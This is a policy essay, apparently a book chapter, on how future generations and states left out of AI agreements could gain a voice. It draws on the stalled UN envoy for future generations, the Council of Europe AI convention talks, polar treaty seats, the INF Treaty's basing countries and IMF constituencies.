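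### From "in the coming weeks" to "on hold"

On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, the UN's policy chief, Guy Ryder, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint an envoy. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury 2026) reports that Ryder expected the appointment "in the coming weeks". The title of the World Federalist Movement's *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations* suggests that campaigners were delighted. A month later the Stimson Center was discussing possible candidates, but the UN had circulated no official shortlist.

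Guterres had already received less money than he requested. He asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact in 2025, and the General Assembly gave him $2.9 million in December 2024, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that follows UN negotiations. In his proposals for the 2026 UN budget, he also asked for regular funding for an Office of the Special Envoy for Future Generations. The member states' budget committee refused to create the envoy post in June 2025.

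The UN keeps a public tracker of its progress on each paragraph of the Declaration. For paragraph 32(a), it set itself a deadline of 31 July 2025 to finish the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals, and it lists both as complete and "ready for consideration when relevant". The committee had already said no by that deadline. The tracker now lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold", pending further decisions by member states.

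Those decisions are part of UN80, a cost-cutting reform that Guterres launched in March 2025, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding. In September 2025 he proposed cutting the 2026 regular budget by 15.1% and the number of posts by 18.8%, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*. A working group on how the UN creates and reviews its mandates led to a General Assembly resolution in March 2026. The Assembly's president held a debate in April on linking the Pact with UN80, which IISD also covered, and a meeting in July on the Pact as a whole, but the post has not been revived.

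Guterres is also about to leave office, as Eco-Business' *The next UN chief must put climate action at the heart* notes. His successor will inherit the terms of reference but will not be bound by his promise, and could appoint an envoy, give the title to an existing official or quietly drop the idea.

The budget crisis is a real obstacle, but probably not the only one. In early 2025 the same governments were considering another new envoy, to combat Islamophobia. The proposed budget was $870,000 for the year, and an existing official would double as the envoy. Delegates urged quick approval of the money, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Urge Swift Funding Approval to Launch Special Envoy Mandate*. A post of that size would take up about 0.02% of the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to appoint that envoy, but had only taken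 note of the one for future generations. That difference in wording seems to have mattered a good deal when it came to funding.

### What the UN has instead

Three things have survived without the envoy. The first is a network of "focal points", staff in each UN body who are responsible for future generations. The UN planned the network's first meeting for early 2026 and set a deadline of 30 June for establishing it and writing its guidance, but the UN's tracker still lists the work as in progress. The second is a Group of Friends of Future Generations, made up of supportive governments and convened by Jamaica and the Netherlands, the two countries that led the negotiations on the Declaration. The third is the 2028 review.

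Tilbury, Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, thinks people should not overlook this less visible work, because an institution changes when specific staff are made responsible for something and new expectations become part of its routines. That is a fair point about the UN's own programmes. A focal point in the World Food Programme, for example, could ask whether a cheaper way of buying grain will leave farmers worse off in twenty years.

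None of the three is an institutional proxy, though. The focal points are employees who advise colleagues alongside their other duties. The Friends are diplomats who represent their own governments and can leave whenever those governments lose interest. The review is a single meeting. If an AI agreement were negotiated now, nobody at the UN would be responsible for assessing its effects on future generations.

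### The EU's commissioner

On 4 March 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact for the Future. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner responsible, also covers youth, culture and sport. Tilbury, who advises the Commission on education and future generations, contrasts the eighteen months the strategy took with the delays at the UN.

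The strategy has three parts. Under "Fair Policymaking", the Commission promises to use foresight and impact assessments, and to make its "Youth Check" part of its formal rules for preparing laws. The check screens major proposals for their effects on young people. "Fair Opportunities" covers education, jobs, housing, health care and the way wealth passes between generations. "Fair Places" covers regions in decline. The Commission will also finish an index that tracks inequality between generations and publish a progress report in early 2028, in time for the UN review.

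Most of the strategy is about people who are already alive, whom the Declaration does not count as future generations. A Youth Check would detect a law that made it harder for 20-year-olds to rent a flat, but might well miss one whose harms start in 2070. Unlike later generations, young Europeans can vote, join parties and complain. The two groups' interests often match, but not always.

Micallef nevertheless has a vote, which the UN's envoy would lack. Commissioners decide jointly on proposals for EU law, so he can argue against a draft before it becomes policy. But he is not independent, because he shares responsibility for whatever the Commission decides.

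| Question | UN envoy, as proposed | EU commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the post? | The Secretary-General alone | National governments and the Commission president, with the European Parliament's approval of the whole Commission |
| Who can remove the holder? | Presumably the Secretary-General | The Commission president, or Parliament by dismissing the whole Commission |
| What would the holder know? | Published documents and whatever UN bodies share | The Commission's own drafts and impact assessments |
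| When is the holder heard? | Largely after UN bodies have decided | While the Commission is drafting |
| What can the holder compel? | Nothing | Nothing alone, but has a vote in the Commission |
| Who could end it? | Member states, by refusing money, or the next Secretary-General | The next Commission, by dropping the portfolio |

### Is the envoy worth having?

Hale and colleagues list five jobs for an envoy. The envoy would encourage governments to apply the Declaration, bring together national bodies such as the Welsh office, publish regular reviews of progress, help produce research on long-term risks, and review important UN decisions for their effects on future people. Organisations consulted on the Declaration largely supported the post because they wanted a "landing zone" for the subject in the UN.

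The fifth job comes closest to representation. In *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, World Federalist Movement – Canada goes a little further by proposing a forum of governments that would receive the envoy's assessments. The organization thinks this would be especially valuable if the envoy concentrated on global existential risks, which would presumably include AI.

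In United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (2025), Adam Day argues that the UN's budget cuts are a reason to appoint an envoy. Governments are choosing among thousands of UN mandates under pressure to save money quickly, and nobody is responsible for adding up the later costs. If the UN saves 20% on disaster response today, for example, the losses from disasters may grow by far more. Day also thinks the envoy could act as an ombudsman for small countries and young people who feel shut out of the reform.

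Under that last suggestion, the envoy would represent both small countries and future generations. Small countries already have ambassadors and votes in the General Assembly, and their interests today can conflict with those of people in 2100. For example, an island state that depends on selling fishing licences may want to sell more of them than its future citizens would like.

Cost is the weakest objection to the envoy. The amounts are tiny, and the School of International Futures' *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* reports that philanthropists are willing to pay. Its companion piece, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, accepts that the UN should not add posts in a crisis without a compelling reason, but argues that there is one for the envoy.

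Private money would solve the budget committee's problem, but a foundation can withdraw its grant as easily as a government can cut a budget, and it has no voters or parliament to answer to. An envoy whose salary came from a technology fortune would also have trouble persuading others that their advice on releasing AI model weights was impartial, even if it was.

A better objection is that an envoy would duplicate existing work. The UN already has the focal points, a Futures Lab that teaches its staff to think about the long term, and officials who work on youth. Many of the organisations that wanted an envoy also warned against duplication. UN80 is partly an attempt to remove it, so an envoy who mostly organised conferences and published examples of good practice would be easy to cut. Independent review of UN decisions is the one job on Hale's list that nobody else seems to be doing, but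 it is also the most likely to annoy the people who control the UN's budget.

The Secretary-General alone would appoint the envoy, although the envoy would review decisions by the organisation the Secretary-General runs. Israel's law at least required a committee to nominate candidates. An open call for candidates and a shortlist approved by the General Assembly would make the choice harder to dismiss, but the process would be slower, and large states might use it to keep out anyone outspoken.

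Hale and colleagues also propose a forum where countries would compare what they are doing for future generations. The most ambitious version would take over the UN's Trusteeship Council, which oversaw decolonisation and stopped work in 1994. But the UN Charter defines that council's functions, and all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so the United States or China could block the change. An informal group of interested states would be much easier to set up, though governments could also ignore it much more easily.

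### What the research on climate proxies concludes

The fullest study of how to design such a body internationally is a Cambridge University Press book on climate change by Peter Lawrence, a lawyer, and Michael Reder, a philosopher. It covers a UN envoy, the International Court of Justice and a UN committee on children's rights. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in the *Conclusion*, call the search for new forms of representation, and collective experiments with them, immensely important for climate policy. They think the main task is to get every law-making body to take future interests into account. They see proxies as a parallel strategy that can put pressure on governments to do so but is not enough on its own.

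A proxy for future people can speak for them, press states to comply with rules that already protect them, and campaign for better rules where those are missing or weak. Climate change has treaties, so a proxy can hold a government to a promise. The voluntary agreements on frontier AI leave little to enforce, so speaking for future people and campaigning for better rules matter more there.

Lawrence and Reder's chapter *Criteria for Evaluating Mechanisms for Representation of Future Generations* examines how to judge the legitimacy and effectiveness of such bodies. They treat the two as distinct but mutually reinforcing, since people are more likely to listen to a body they consider legitimate and to accept one that gets results. They emphasize legitimacy because they attribute the failure of the High Commissioner proposal to a lack of support from developing countries.

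This is why they want proposals for proxies to find common ground with development policy. A government that is struggling to pay for clinics may see an official who represents the people of 2100 as a way for rich countries to lecture it about growth. It might think differently about an official who also argued for poor countries to get the benefits of AI, because those countries' future citizens will need them too.

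The book's main limitation for anyone drafting an AI agreement is that its case studies do not include treaty negotiations. Lawrence and Reder acknowledge this and recommend the subject for further research. A proxy's arguments may have a quite different effect in late-night bargaining, where negotiators lack the procedure and rules that a committee follows when it hears a complaint.

### An agreement between two or three states

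Neither the envoy nor the EU commissioner could stop, delay or amend an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and neither would have a right to see the draft. Day acknowledges that an envoy could not force states to do anything, even within the UN. The review function that Hale and colleagues propose covers UN decisions, so it would not apply to the US–China incident channel. Under the 2013 design for a High Commissioner, the office would have advised individual governments only when they asked, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to ask.

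The envoy could still read whatever the two sides published, ask questions in public and raise the matter in the yearly report to the General Assembly, where the other 191 members would hear it. After the Shenzhen meeting, for instance, an envoy could usefully have asked which military decisions the two presidents meant, and governments with less to lose could have repeated the question. But the envoy would have had only a few press statements to work from. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, but the rule doesn't cover understandings between leaders.

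An envoy who pressed too hard would also be criticising the UN's two largest funders. Both can veto candidates for Secretary-General, and the Secretary-General could dismiss the envoy at any time.

Micallef has even less influence over a deal that does not include the EU. The EU affects such a deal mainly through its market rules, which would exist without him. He would have more influence if the EU were the third party. The Commission usually negotiates international agreements for the EU, as it did for the Council of Europe's AI convention, so he could ask his colleagues to assess a clause's effects on later generations before accepting it. However, another commissioner is responsible for AI, and Micallef's strategy is mainly about schooling, jobs, housing and regions in Europe, so he might not consider future people elsewhere.

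## Giving outside states a seat without a vote

A UN envoy could comment on an agreement between Washington and Beijing only after the two governments had announced it. A state that wants to change the terms has to be present while the parties are still negotiating. If they won't accept it as a party, it can ask to attend as an observer. Observers have no vote, and many aren't allowed to speak or see every document. But an observer state sends its own diplomats, who know what it wants, while a proxy sometimes has to guess.

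The parties have reasons to refuse, since each extra delegation takes up time and might leak the drafts. Whether they should admit outside states anyway depends partly on what happens to agreements that start without them.

### Start small or start wide

Adan set out both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the essay as her own view.

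The argument for a small group is that fewer parties agree faster, and that most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies. A small group's rules can also spread later, as the EU's data protection law did. A global minimum tax on companies also began in the OECD and the G20, and more than 130 countries later joined.

Adan accepts that these points have merit but thinks policymakers underrate the case for including more countries. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, so an agreement among a few countries will eventually need the rest. On some problems, one absent country could defeat the agreement. If it fails to stop people publishing software that helps design biological weapons, for example, the consequences could be global. Countries that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and they can object to terms that would make it hard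 for them to join later. Excluded countries may turn to a rival group. Adan also argues that they have useful expertise, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply.

The two sides are partly thinking of different agreements. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that no company may train a model above a certain size until outside testers have examined its predecessor. Nearly all the companies that could train such a model are in those two countries, so the agreement could work without Kenya's help. An agreement to keep dangerous biological software off the internet would need the help of every country where somebody could upload it, including Kenya. So the small-group argument is much stronger for limits on training than for limits on publication. Kenya's moral claim to a hearing is the same in both cases, because Kenyans would suffer if either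 agreement failed.

Adan's warning about rival groups has held up. She expected China to court the countries the West left out, and China has since founded its World AI Cooperation Organization. It might have done so anyway, because it had its own reasons for wanting a forum it could lead.

### An investment treaty and a tax

Adan's main examples of early exclusion going wrong are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. She thinks both failed at least partly because the excluded countries came to distrust them.

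The Multilateral Agreement on Investment is a nearly pure test of starting with a small group of countries. OECD members, most of them rich, began negotiating it in 1995 to protect foreign investors, and planned to open the finished treaty to other countries. A few non-members, including Argentina and Brazil, attended as observers. Campaigners put a leaked draft online in 1997 and organised protests against it. France pulled out in October 1998, and the talks ended that December.

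This supports Adan only in part. Developing countries never had the chance to reject the treaty, because negotiations collapsed among the governments writing it, which disagreed about protection for national film industries, American sanctions law and the long lists of exceptions each wanted. More delegations would not have settled these disputes. The anti-counterfeiting agreement also failed among the parties that negotiated it, when the European Parliament voted it down in 2012.

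The later talks on investment are better evidence. Supporters moved the subject to the World Trade Organization, which decides by consensus and has many developing countries as members. Those countries resisted, and in 2004 the members dropped investment from their round of trade talks. However, many of these governments disliked the substance of the proposed rules as well as their origin, so they might also have refused a treaty they had helped to draft.

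The minimum tax, which Adan lists as a success for the small-group approach, may be the best example for her own side. In 2016 the OECD opened its work on corporate tax to all countries, on condition that newcomers accepted standards the OECD and G20 had already settled. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 participating governments backed the deal that included the minimum tax. Kenya and Nigeria were among the four that didn't. Two years later, African governments proposed that the UN negotiate its own tax convention, and the General Assembly agreed by 125 votes to 48, with most rich countries against. The small group's rules spread, as its supporters had hoped, but the outsiders then started a second negotiation in a forum where they had the majority.

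### Seats in the Arctic and the Antarctic

Governments that do want outsiders in the room have several kinds of seat to choose from. Two polar institutions offer the clearest contrasts.

The eight countries with Arctic territory founded the Arctic Council in 1996 with the Ottawa Declaration, and only they make its decisions, by consensus. Thirteen other states, including China, India, Japan and Britain, attend as observers. To qualify, a state has to recognise the sovereignty of the Arctic states and show that it has something to contribute. Because decisions require consensus, any member can keep an applicant out. Canada held up the EU's application because the EU had banned trade in seal products. After the two settled that dispute, Russia held up the application. The council has let the EU attend meetings in the meantime.

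Observer states have a modest role. They may speak in lower-level meetings if the chair allows it, after everyone else has finished, but may only submit written statements to ministers. They can fund projects but normally can't contribute more than the Arctic states, which stops a rich observer from buying influence. They keep their status only as long as all the ministers agree that they should.

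Six Indigenous organisations, such as the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Saami Council, have a much better seat. The Ottawa Declaration created their category, Permanent Participants, to provide for their "active participation and full consultation". They sit at the table with ministers, speak in debates and can propose agenda items. The eight states must hear them before making a decision, but can still decide against them.

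An organisation can become a Permanent Participant if it represents one Indigenous people living in several Arctic states, or several Indigenous peoples living in one. This is the nearest existing model for people whose own government does not speak for them, such as the Uyghurs. The Russian Permanent Participant, RAIPON, shows the model's weakness. Russia's justice ministry suspended RAIPON, the association of the country's northern Indigenous peoples, in 2012. It resumed work in 2013 under a new president who sat in the Russian parliament for the ruling party. RAIPON kept its seat throughout, but it is unclear whether it could still contradict Moscow. A Uyghur organisation inside China would face similar pressure, so a similar seat for Uyghurs would have to go to people in exile.

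The Arctic seats also depend on the states being willing to meet. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members stopped attending, and the right to full consultation had little effect until work gradually resumed. These seats are also untested on security, because the Ottawa Declaration excludes military matters from the council's work.

Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 without asking permission, and takes on the same basic duties as the twelve founders, including the ban on military bases. But only the 29 "consultative parties" make decisions, and there are about as many non-consultative parties. Under Article IX, a state that joins later can take part in decisions only while it shows its interest through "substantial scientific research activity", such as setting up a station. The existing consultative parties judge whether it has done enough.

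| Seat | Who lets the holder in? | May it speak? | What can it see? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council observer state | All eight member states | In lower-level meetings, if the chair agrees; to ministers, only in writing | Papers for meetings it may attend | In principle, any one member state |
| Arctic Permanent Participant | All eight member states | Yes, at every level | Most of what the member states see | The Ottawa Declaration has no procedure for removal |
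| Antarctic non-consultative party | Nobody; any UN member may join | Yes, but it takes no part in decisions | Meeting papers | Nobody; the treaty has no expulsion clause |

Non-consultative parties could not attend the main Antarctic meetings until 1983. That year Malaysia, which had not joined the treaty, complained to the UN General Assembly that a club of rich countries was running Antarctica. The consultative parties soon invited the non-consultative parties to their meetings and gave Brazil and India consultative status. The number of consultative parties grew from 14 in 1982 to 26 at the end of 1990. Malaysia's complaint was not the only cause, because talks about mining in Antarctica were also attracting new members. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 as a non-consultative party.

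An AI agreement could follow the Antarctic Treaty in letting outside states earn a vote through useful work, such as running a laboratory that tests models. The requirement would need to be modest enough for countries like Kenya to meet. The Antarctic example is somewhat encouraging, since the Netherlands became a consultative party, with a vote, in 1990 without a station of its own. But promotion requires consensus, so existing members can use their consent to bargain for other things. At the 2024 meeting in India, the consultative parties could not agree to promote either Canada, which had allies among them, or Belarus, which had Russia's support.

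### Did observers change the Council of Europe's AI convention?

Outside states may be allowed to speak without having their views considered. The best evidence on AI comes from the Council of Europe's AI convention, which a committee drafted from 2022 to 2024. Only the council's 46 member states could vote. According to the Council of Europe, eleven non-members also took part: five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and the Holy See. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that none was from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

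Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the negotiations from documents and interviews. Comparing each side's aims with the treaty's contents gives a rough measure of how much each side achieved.

| Participant | Vote? | What it wanted | What the treaty does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Leave private companies out unless a state chooses to cover them | Mostly follows this approach, but each state must declare how it will deal with companies |
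| United States | No | Cover national security uses of AI | Excludes them |
| European Commission | Through the EU's member states | Cover companies by default | Does not |
| European Commission | Through the EU's member states | Exclude national security | Does so |
| Campaign groups | No | Cover companies and national security, with enforceable rights | Does neither, but requires impact assessments |
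| Companies | No | High-level principles and no new direct duties | Follows this |

The United States had no vote, but it won the most contentious argument in the talks. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. Of the five, only the UK is a member state with a vote. EU officials wanted a treaty that the United States would join, so threatening not to sign gave it more influence than a vote would have. Peru attended on similar terms and could have made the same threat, but few delegations would have changed the text to keep it.

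Companies' representatives got nearly everything they asked for and said little, because most governments already agreed with them. An observer getting what it wanted is therefore weak evidence that it had influence. The campaign groups are a better test, since many governments opposed them. They lost on the main issues but won a requirement for signatories to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also got some wording into the official commentary on the treaty.

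Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups, universities and industry could attend the committee's full meetings, but the governments moved the drafting to a smaller group open only to states. The representatives might have won more if they had been present for the drafting. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for the smaller group, so that countries' positions would not become public. By this account, the council's secretariat recorded the move in the minutes as a formal decision, although nobody had formally made it. Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group was quicker and that leaks had been disrupting the talks.

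The drafting group's papers were confidential, which made it hard for the representatives to consult their own members. Any delegate for absent states would face the same problem if they could see the draft of an AI agreement but not show it to the governments they spoke for, so those governments could not correct them.

Attending the talks also gave the eleven non-members the right to sign the convention straight away. Under Article 31, other non-members can join only once the treaty is in force and every existing party has approved an invitation. The treaty comes into force after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2026 the Council of Europe listed only the EU as a party, so a state that had not taken part in the drafting, such as Ghana, could not yet have joined.

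The treaty had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Five are non-members of the Council: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Eleven non-members helped to draft the treaty, so fewer than half of them have signed it. This counts against the theory that early inclusion secures commitment, particularly in Latin America, where only Uruguay has signed out of the five countries that took part. Okolo and Raji would probably not be surprised, since they argue that countries of the global majority should help to originate agreements rather than attend "on the sidelines".

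The United States did much to weaken the treaty but may never be bound by it. Hoxtell thinks ratification under President Trump is highly unlikely. The Europeans gave up automatic coverage of companies to win an American signature, and every other party is left with the weaker text. When the EU ratified in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through its own AI Act, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*. People in countries without such a law have no equivalent protection.

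### An inner group of sixteen

The AI summits have a different problem, since their guest list changes with each host. Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed a fixed structure with two tracks. A small group of leading countries would run Track 1, on governing the most advanced AI. Track 2, on how AI can serve the public interest, would be open to a wider set of countries invited by the host or a committee of Track 1 members.

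The suggested criteria for Track 1 are a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its existing or planned regulation. Velasco and colleagues think the group might consist of Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK, the US and the EU.

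All 16 attended the Bletchley Park summit. The proposal would move the summit's other 13 participants to the outer track: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Every African and Latin American country at the summit would lose its place in the discussion of dangerous AI, though it could still take part in discussions of AI's benefits.

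The effects would extend beyond attendance to hosting. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host a summit or choose between the bids. Hosting would rotate between regions where feasible, but no country in Africa or Latin America would be eligible to bid.

The case for this design is the usual one for small groups. Velasco and colleagues say a smaller group can reach concrete results more effectively, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in other institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They want the summits to keep in regular contact with the UN and reflect the concerns of the global South, but accept that a selective group would lose some legitimacy. Adan is one of the paper's 30 authors, although the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

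The criteria are harder to defend than the principle of a small group. None of them measures how much an agreement would affect a country, so a state with no AI industry cannot qualify, however much it has to lose. Kenya has a fair claim even on the existing criteria. When the paper came out, nine countries belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, which cooperate on testing models, and all except Kenya are on the Track 1 list. Schwab and colleagues also found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

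Velasco and colleagues would also bring the leading AI companies into Track 1, with observer status if only countries can be members. This makes sense because the companies build the systems, but it weakens the argument that the talks have to stay small. Talks that can fit half a dozen companies as observers who comment can also fit a few of the countries that would have to live with their products. Letting Track 2 countries fill two or three observer seats themselves would slow the talks very little.

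### The missile treaty of 1987

Neither track would help much if the two leading powers made their agreement outside the summits. The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated and signed it alone, although many of the missiles and most of their likely targets were in other countries.

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed to put new American missiles in Europe and, at the same time, to offer Moscow talks on limiting both sides' weapons. Their plans (NATO, 1979) included a high-level body where the allies would consult each other about the talks, which became the Special Consultative Group.

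The group had no representative at the negotiations. A British defence minister said in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 June 1981 vol 7 c125* (1981) that it supported American efforts to negotiate and reported to NATO ministers at their twice-yearly meetings. A senior Foreign Office official led the British delegation. Each ally therefore spoke through its own officials, who could get fresh instructions from home. The group met before the talks opened in 1981, and ministers still called it their main channel in 1986.

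It is less clear how well this worked. Canadian diplomats complained about NATO consultation in a series of cables in February 1986. According to the Wilson Center's *Washington, DC to Department of External Affairs (Canada), 'Alliance Problems Over INF'* (1986), the group aired allies' views and held briefings, but the Americans also used it to share a new negotiating position just before presenting it to the Soviets. By then allies could hardly change anything. One of the cables, borrowing from Churchill, called the system "the worst form, except all those other forms that have been tried".

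Eight months later, Reagan and Gorbachev bypassed the consultative group. Meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing to scrap all their ballistic missiles, which would have upended NATO's defence plans and which the allies had never discussed. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the following month to repair the damage. A consultative group can comment on positions that officials prepare in advance, but not on proposals that two leaders come up with at a summit. This is a serious limitation for AI agreements, because those between Trump and Xi have also come out of leaders' meetings.

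The allies still had a good deal of influence on the final treaty. In the summer of 1987 NATO's foreign ministers approved the Soviet proposal, which *Milestones*, a US State Department history, describes as removing the last major obstacle. West Germany also owned 72 older missiles with American warheads. The treaty could not bind West Germany, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to scrap the missiles once the two powers had eliminated theirs.

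Japan was also affected but had no place in NATO's group. Under an earlier version of the deal, the Soviet Union would have kept 100 warheads in Asia. The Japanese government objected directly to Washington, and in July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give them up as well. Japan's objection was not the only reason for the change, since a complete ban was also easier to verify.

These countries had influence because the Americans needed them to host missiles. They had agreed to do so despite large protests, and they could have changed their minds. But their dependence on the United States kept some of them quiet. *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, a history of British policy, quotes foreign secretary Francis Pym warning that any hint of second thoughts about the missiles could endanger "the whole enterprise" and have an extremely serious effect on the Americans. A country that relies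 on American chips may be just as reluctant to criticise an American draft agreement.

### Inspectors on other people's territory

The treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's missile sites, and some of the American sites were in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. The two powers could not by themselves give each other the right to send inspectors into those countries, so they needed the countries' consent as well as their political support.

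The treaty therefore defined a "basing country" as any other country whose territory held the missiles, their launchers or their support structures after 1 November 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). The United States and its five host countries signed a separate agreement in Brussels on 11 December, three days after the treaty, confirming that the inspections could go ahead. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet missiles stood, consented through diplomatic notes, according to Reagan's message to the Senate (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*).

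Belgium also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union in February 1988. Records of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives show that the government put both documents before parliament. This gave Belgian politicians a formal say on Soviet inspectors entering the country through Brussels airport, but not on the treaty itself.

The hosts gave their consent very late, when the treaty already existed and a Belgian refusal would have put at risk an agreement that was popular in much of Europe. The five governments agreed to help the United States carry out its obligations but got no say in how the two powers interpreted the treaty or when they ended it. When the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, the hosts had no legal means of keeping the treaty in force. The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) drew lessons from the 1979 experience for NATO's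 next nuclear debate. It recommended that consultation involve all allies equally and that the United States "lead but listen".

### What the precedent would mean for AI

Data centres are the obvious equivalent of missile bases. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of powerful models and wanted to check each other's compliance, some of the computers would be in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors would need the host's permission to enter, so Malaysia could ask for warnings of AI incidents or access to test results in return. It would do better to ask before the two powers signed, while they could still change the text.

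A standing consultative group on the NATO model could help with that. The 1986 cables suggest adding a minimum notice period, so that members see a new position weeks before the other side does. Members would also need permission to discuss drafts with specialists in their own governments. The United States might find such a group easier to accept than a global body, since it would be consulting its partners about its own negotiating position, as it did for most of the 1980s. China has no alliance like NATO, and a parallel group of countries that use Chinese models would have less experience of disagreeing with Beijing. East Germany and Czechoslovakia similarly had little freedom to refuse the Soviet Union.

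The model does least for countries that neither power needs. Austria and Sweden were within range of Soviet missiles in the 1980s, but they had no seat in NATO's group and no bases on their territory. Kenya would be similarly placed under a US–China agreement on AI. It hosts too little computing power for its refusal to matter, and its signature alone would be worth no more to the negotiators than Peru's was in Strasbourg. It would have a better chance of a hearing if it asked jointly with other countries in the same position.

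## Speaking through blocs and forums open to every state

Countries that want to be heard as a group must first agree on what to say and who will say it. Unlike a commissioner for future generations, their spokesperson is authorised by those they represent. The group can share a seat at a meeting convened by others or go to a forum open to every government.

### A dozen countries, one director

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has about 190 member countries but only 25 executive directors on the board that approves its loans. The United States, China, Japan and a few other large members each elect their own director. The other 180 or so countries form groups called constituencies, and each group elects one director every two years.

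Governments choose their own partners, and some of the groupings are odd. Switzerland sits with Poland and several Central Asian countries, and Swiss and Polish officials take turns as director. Canada shares a seat with Ireland and many Caribbean states and always supplies the director, since it holds most of the group's votes. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries rotate the post. Their governments agree on a common position before the board meets and send it as an instruction to their Washington office.

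A director has to cast all the constituency's votes the same way. If Ireland supports a loan and Barbados opposes it, the director can record the disagreement but can't split the vote. The governments also can't dismiss a director before the two-year term ends. In July 2013 Paulo Nogueira Batista, who represented Brazil and ten smaller countries, abstained on a payment to Greece. Brazil's finance minister complained that nobody had consulted him and told the head of the IMF that Brazil supported the payment, but the board had already voted. Batista stayed until 2015. If Brazil couldn't control its own official, smaller members of the group such as Cape Verde had little hope of doing so.

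Constituencies, in which several countries share one seat, would solve a problem that troubled the campaign groups in Strasbourg, who could not show their own members drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention. IMF directors receive the board's confidential papers and pass them to the governments that elected them, so officials in Barbados can object before a vote. Each director also has a staffed office, which few small countries could afford alone. If the 191 UN members outside the US–China incident channel formed 20 constituencies, each seat would represent nine or ten countries.

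A seat on the IMF's board doesn't bring much power by itself. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa share three directors, one of whom the IMF added in November 2024, and the region holds about 5% of the votes. The United States holds over 16%, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%. Chad has a director to represent it, but the other directors can usually make decisions without its vote.

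### The African Union's seat in the G20

The African Union (AU), which has 55 members, became a permanent member of the G20 at the New Delhi summit in September 2023, after years of attending as a guest. Until then, South Africa had been the only African member, and it represented only itself. Senegal's president, Macky Sall, had campaigned for full AU membership while he chaired the union, and India took up the proposal as host.

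The chair of the African Union (AU) represents the bloc at G20 summits, with support from the AU Commission, the AU's permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a different head of state each year. Comoros held it when the AU gained its G20 seat, followed by Mauritania and Angola. This yearly change makes it hard to pursue any goal for long, so much depends on the Commission's staff. They can work from the continental AI strategy that African ministers endorsed in July 2024.

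The African Union (AU) cannot commit its members on AI in the way the European Commission can commit EU members on trade. If the AU's chair promised Washington that African governments would take down dangerous software, each of the 55 member states would still decide whether to comply. That gives other G20 members less reason to make concessions to the AU.

The seat also depends on the host, because the G20 has no treaty or rulebook. In November 2025 President Trump said that the United States would not invite South Africa, a founding member, to the 2026 summit in Miami.

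### How the Group of 77 negotiated on AI

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 in 1964. It now has 134 members and is the largest bloc at the UN. China joins its statements, so diplomats call it "the Group of 77 and China". The chair rotates every year among Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Members settle positions by consensus, and a few diplomats then negotiate for all of them.

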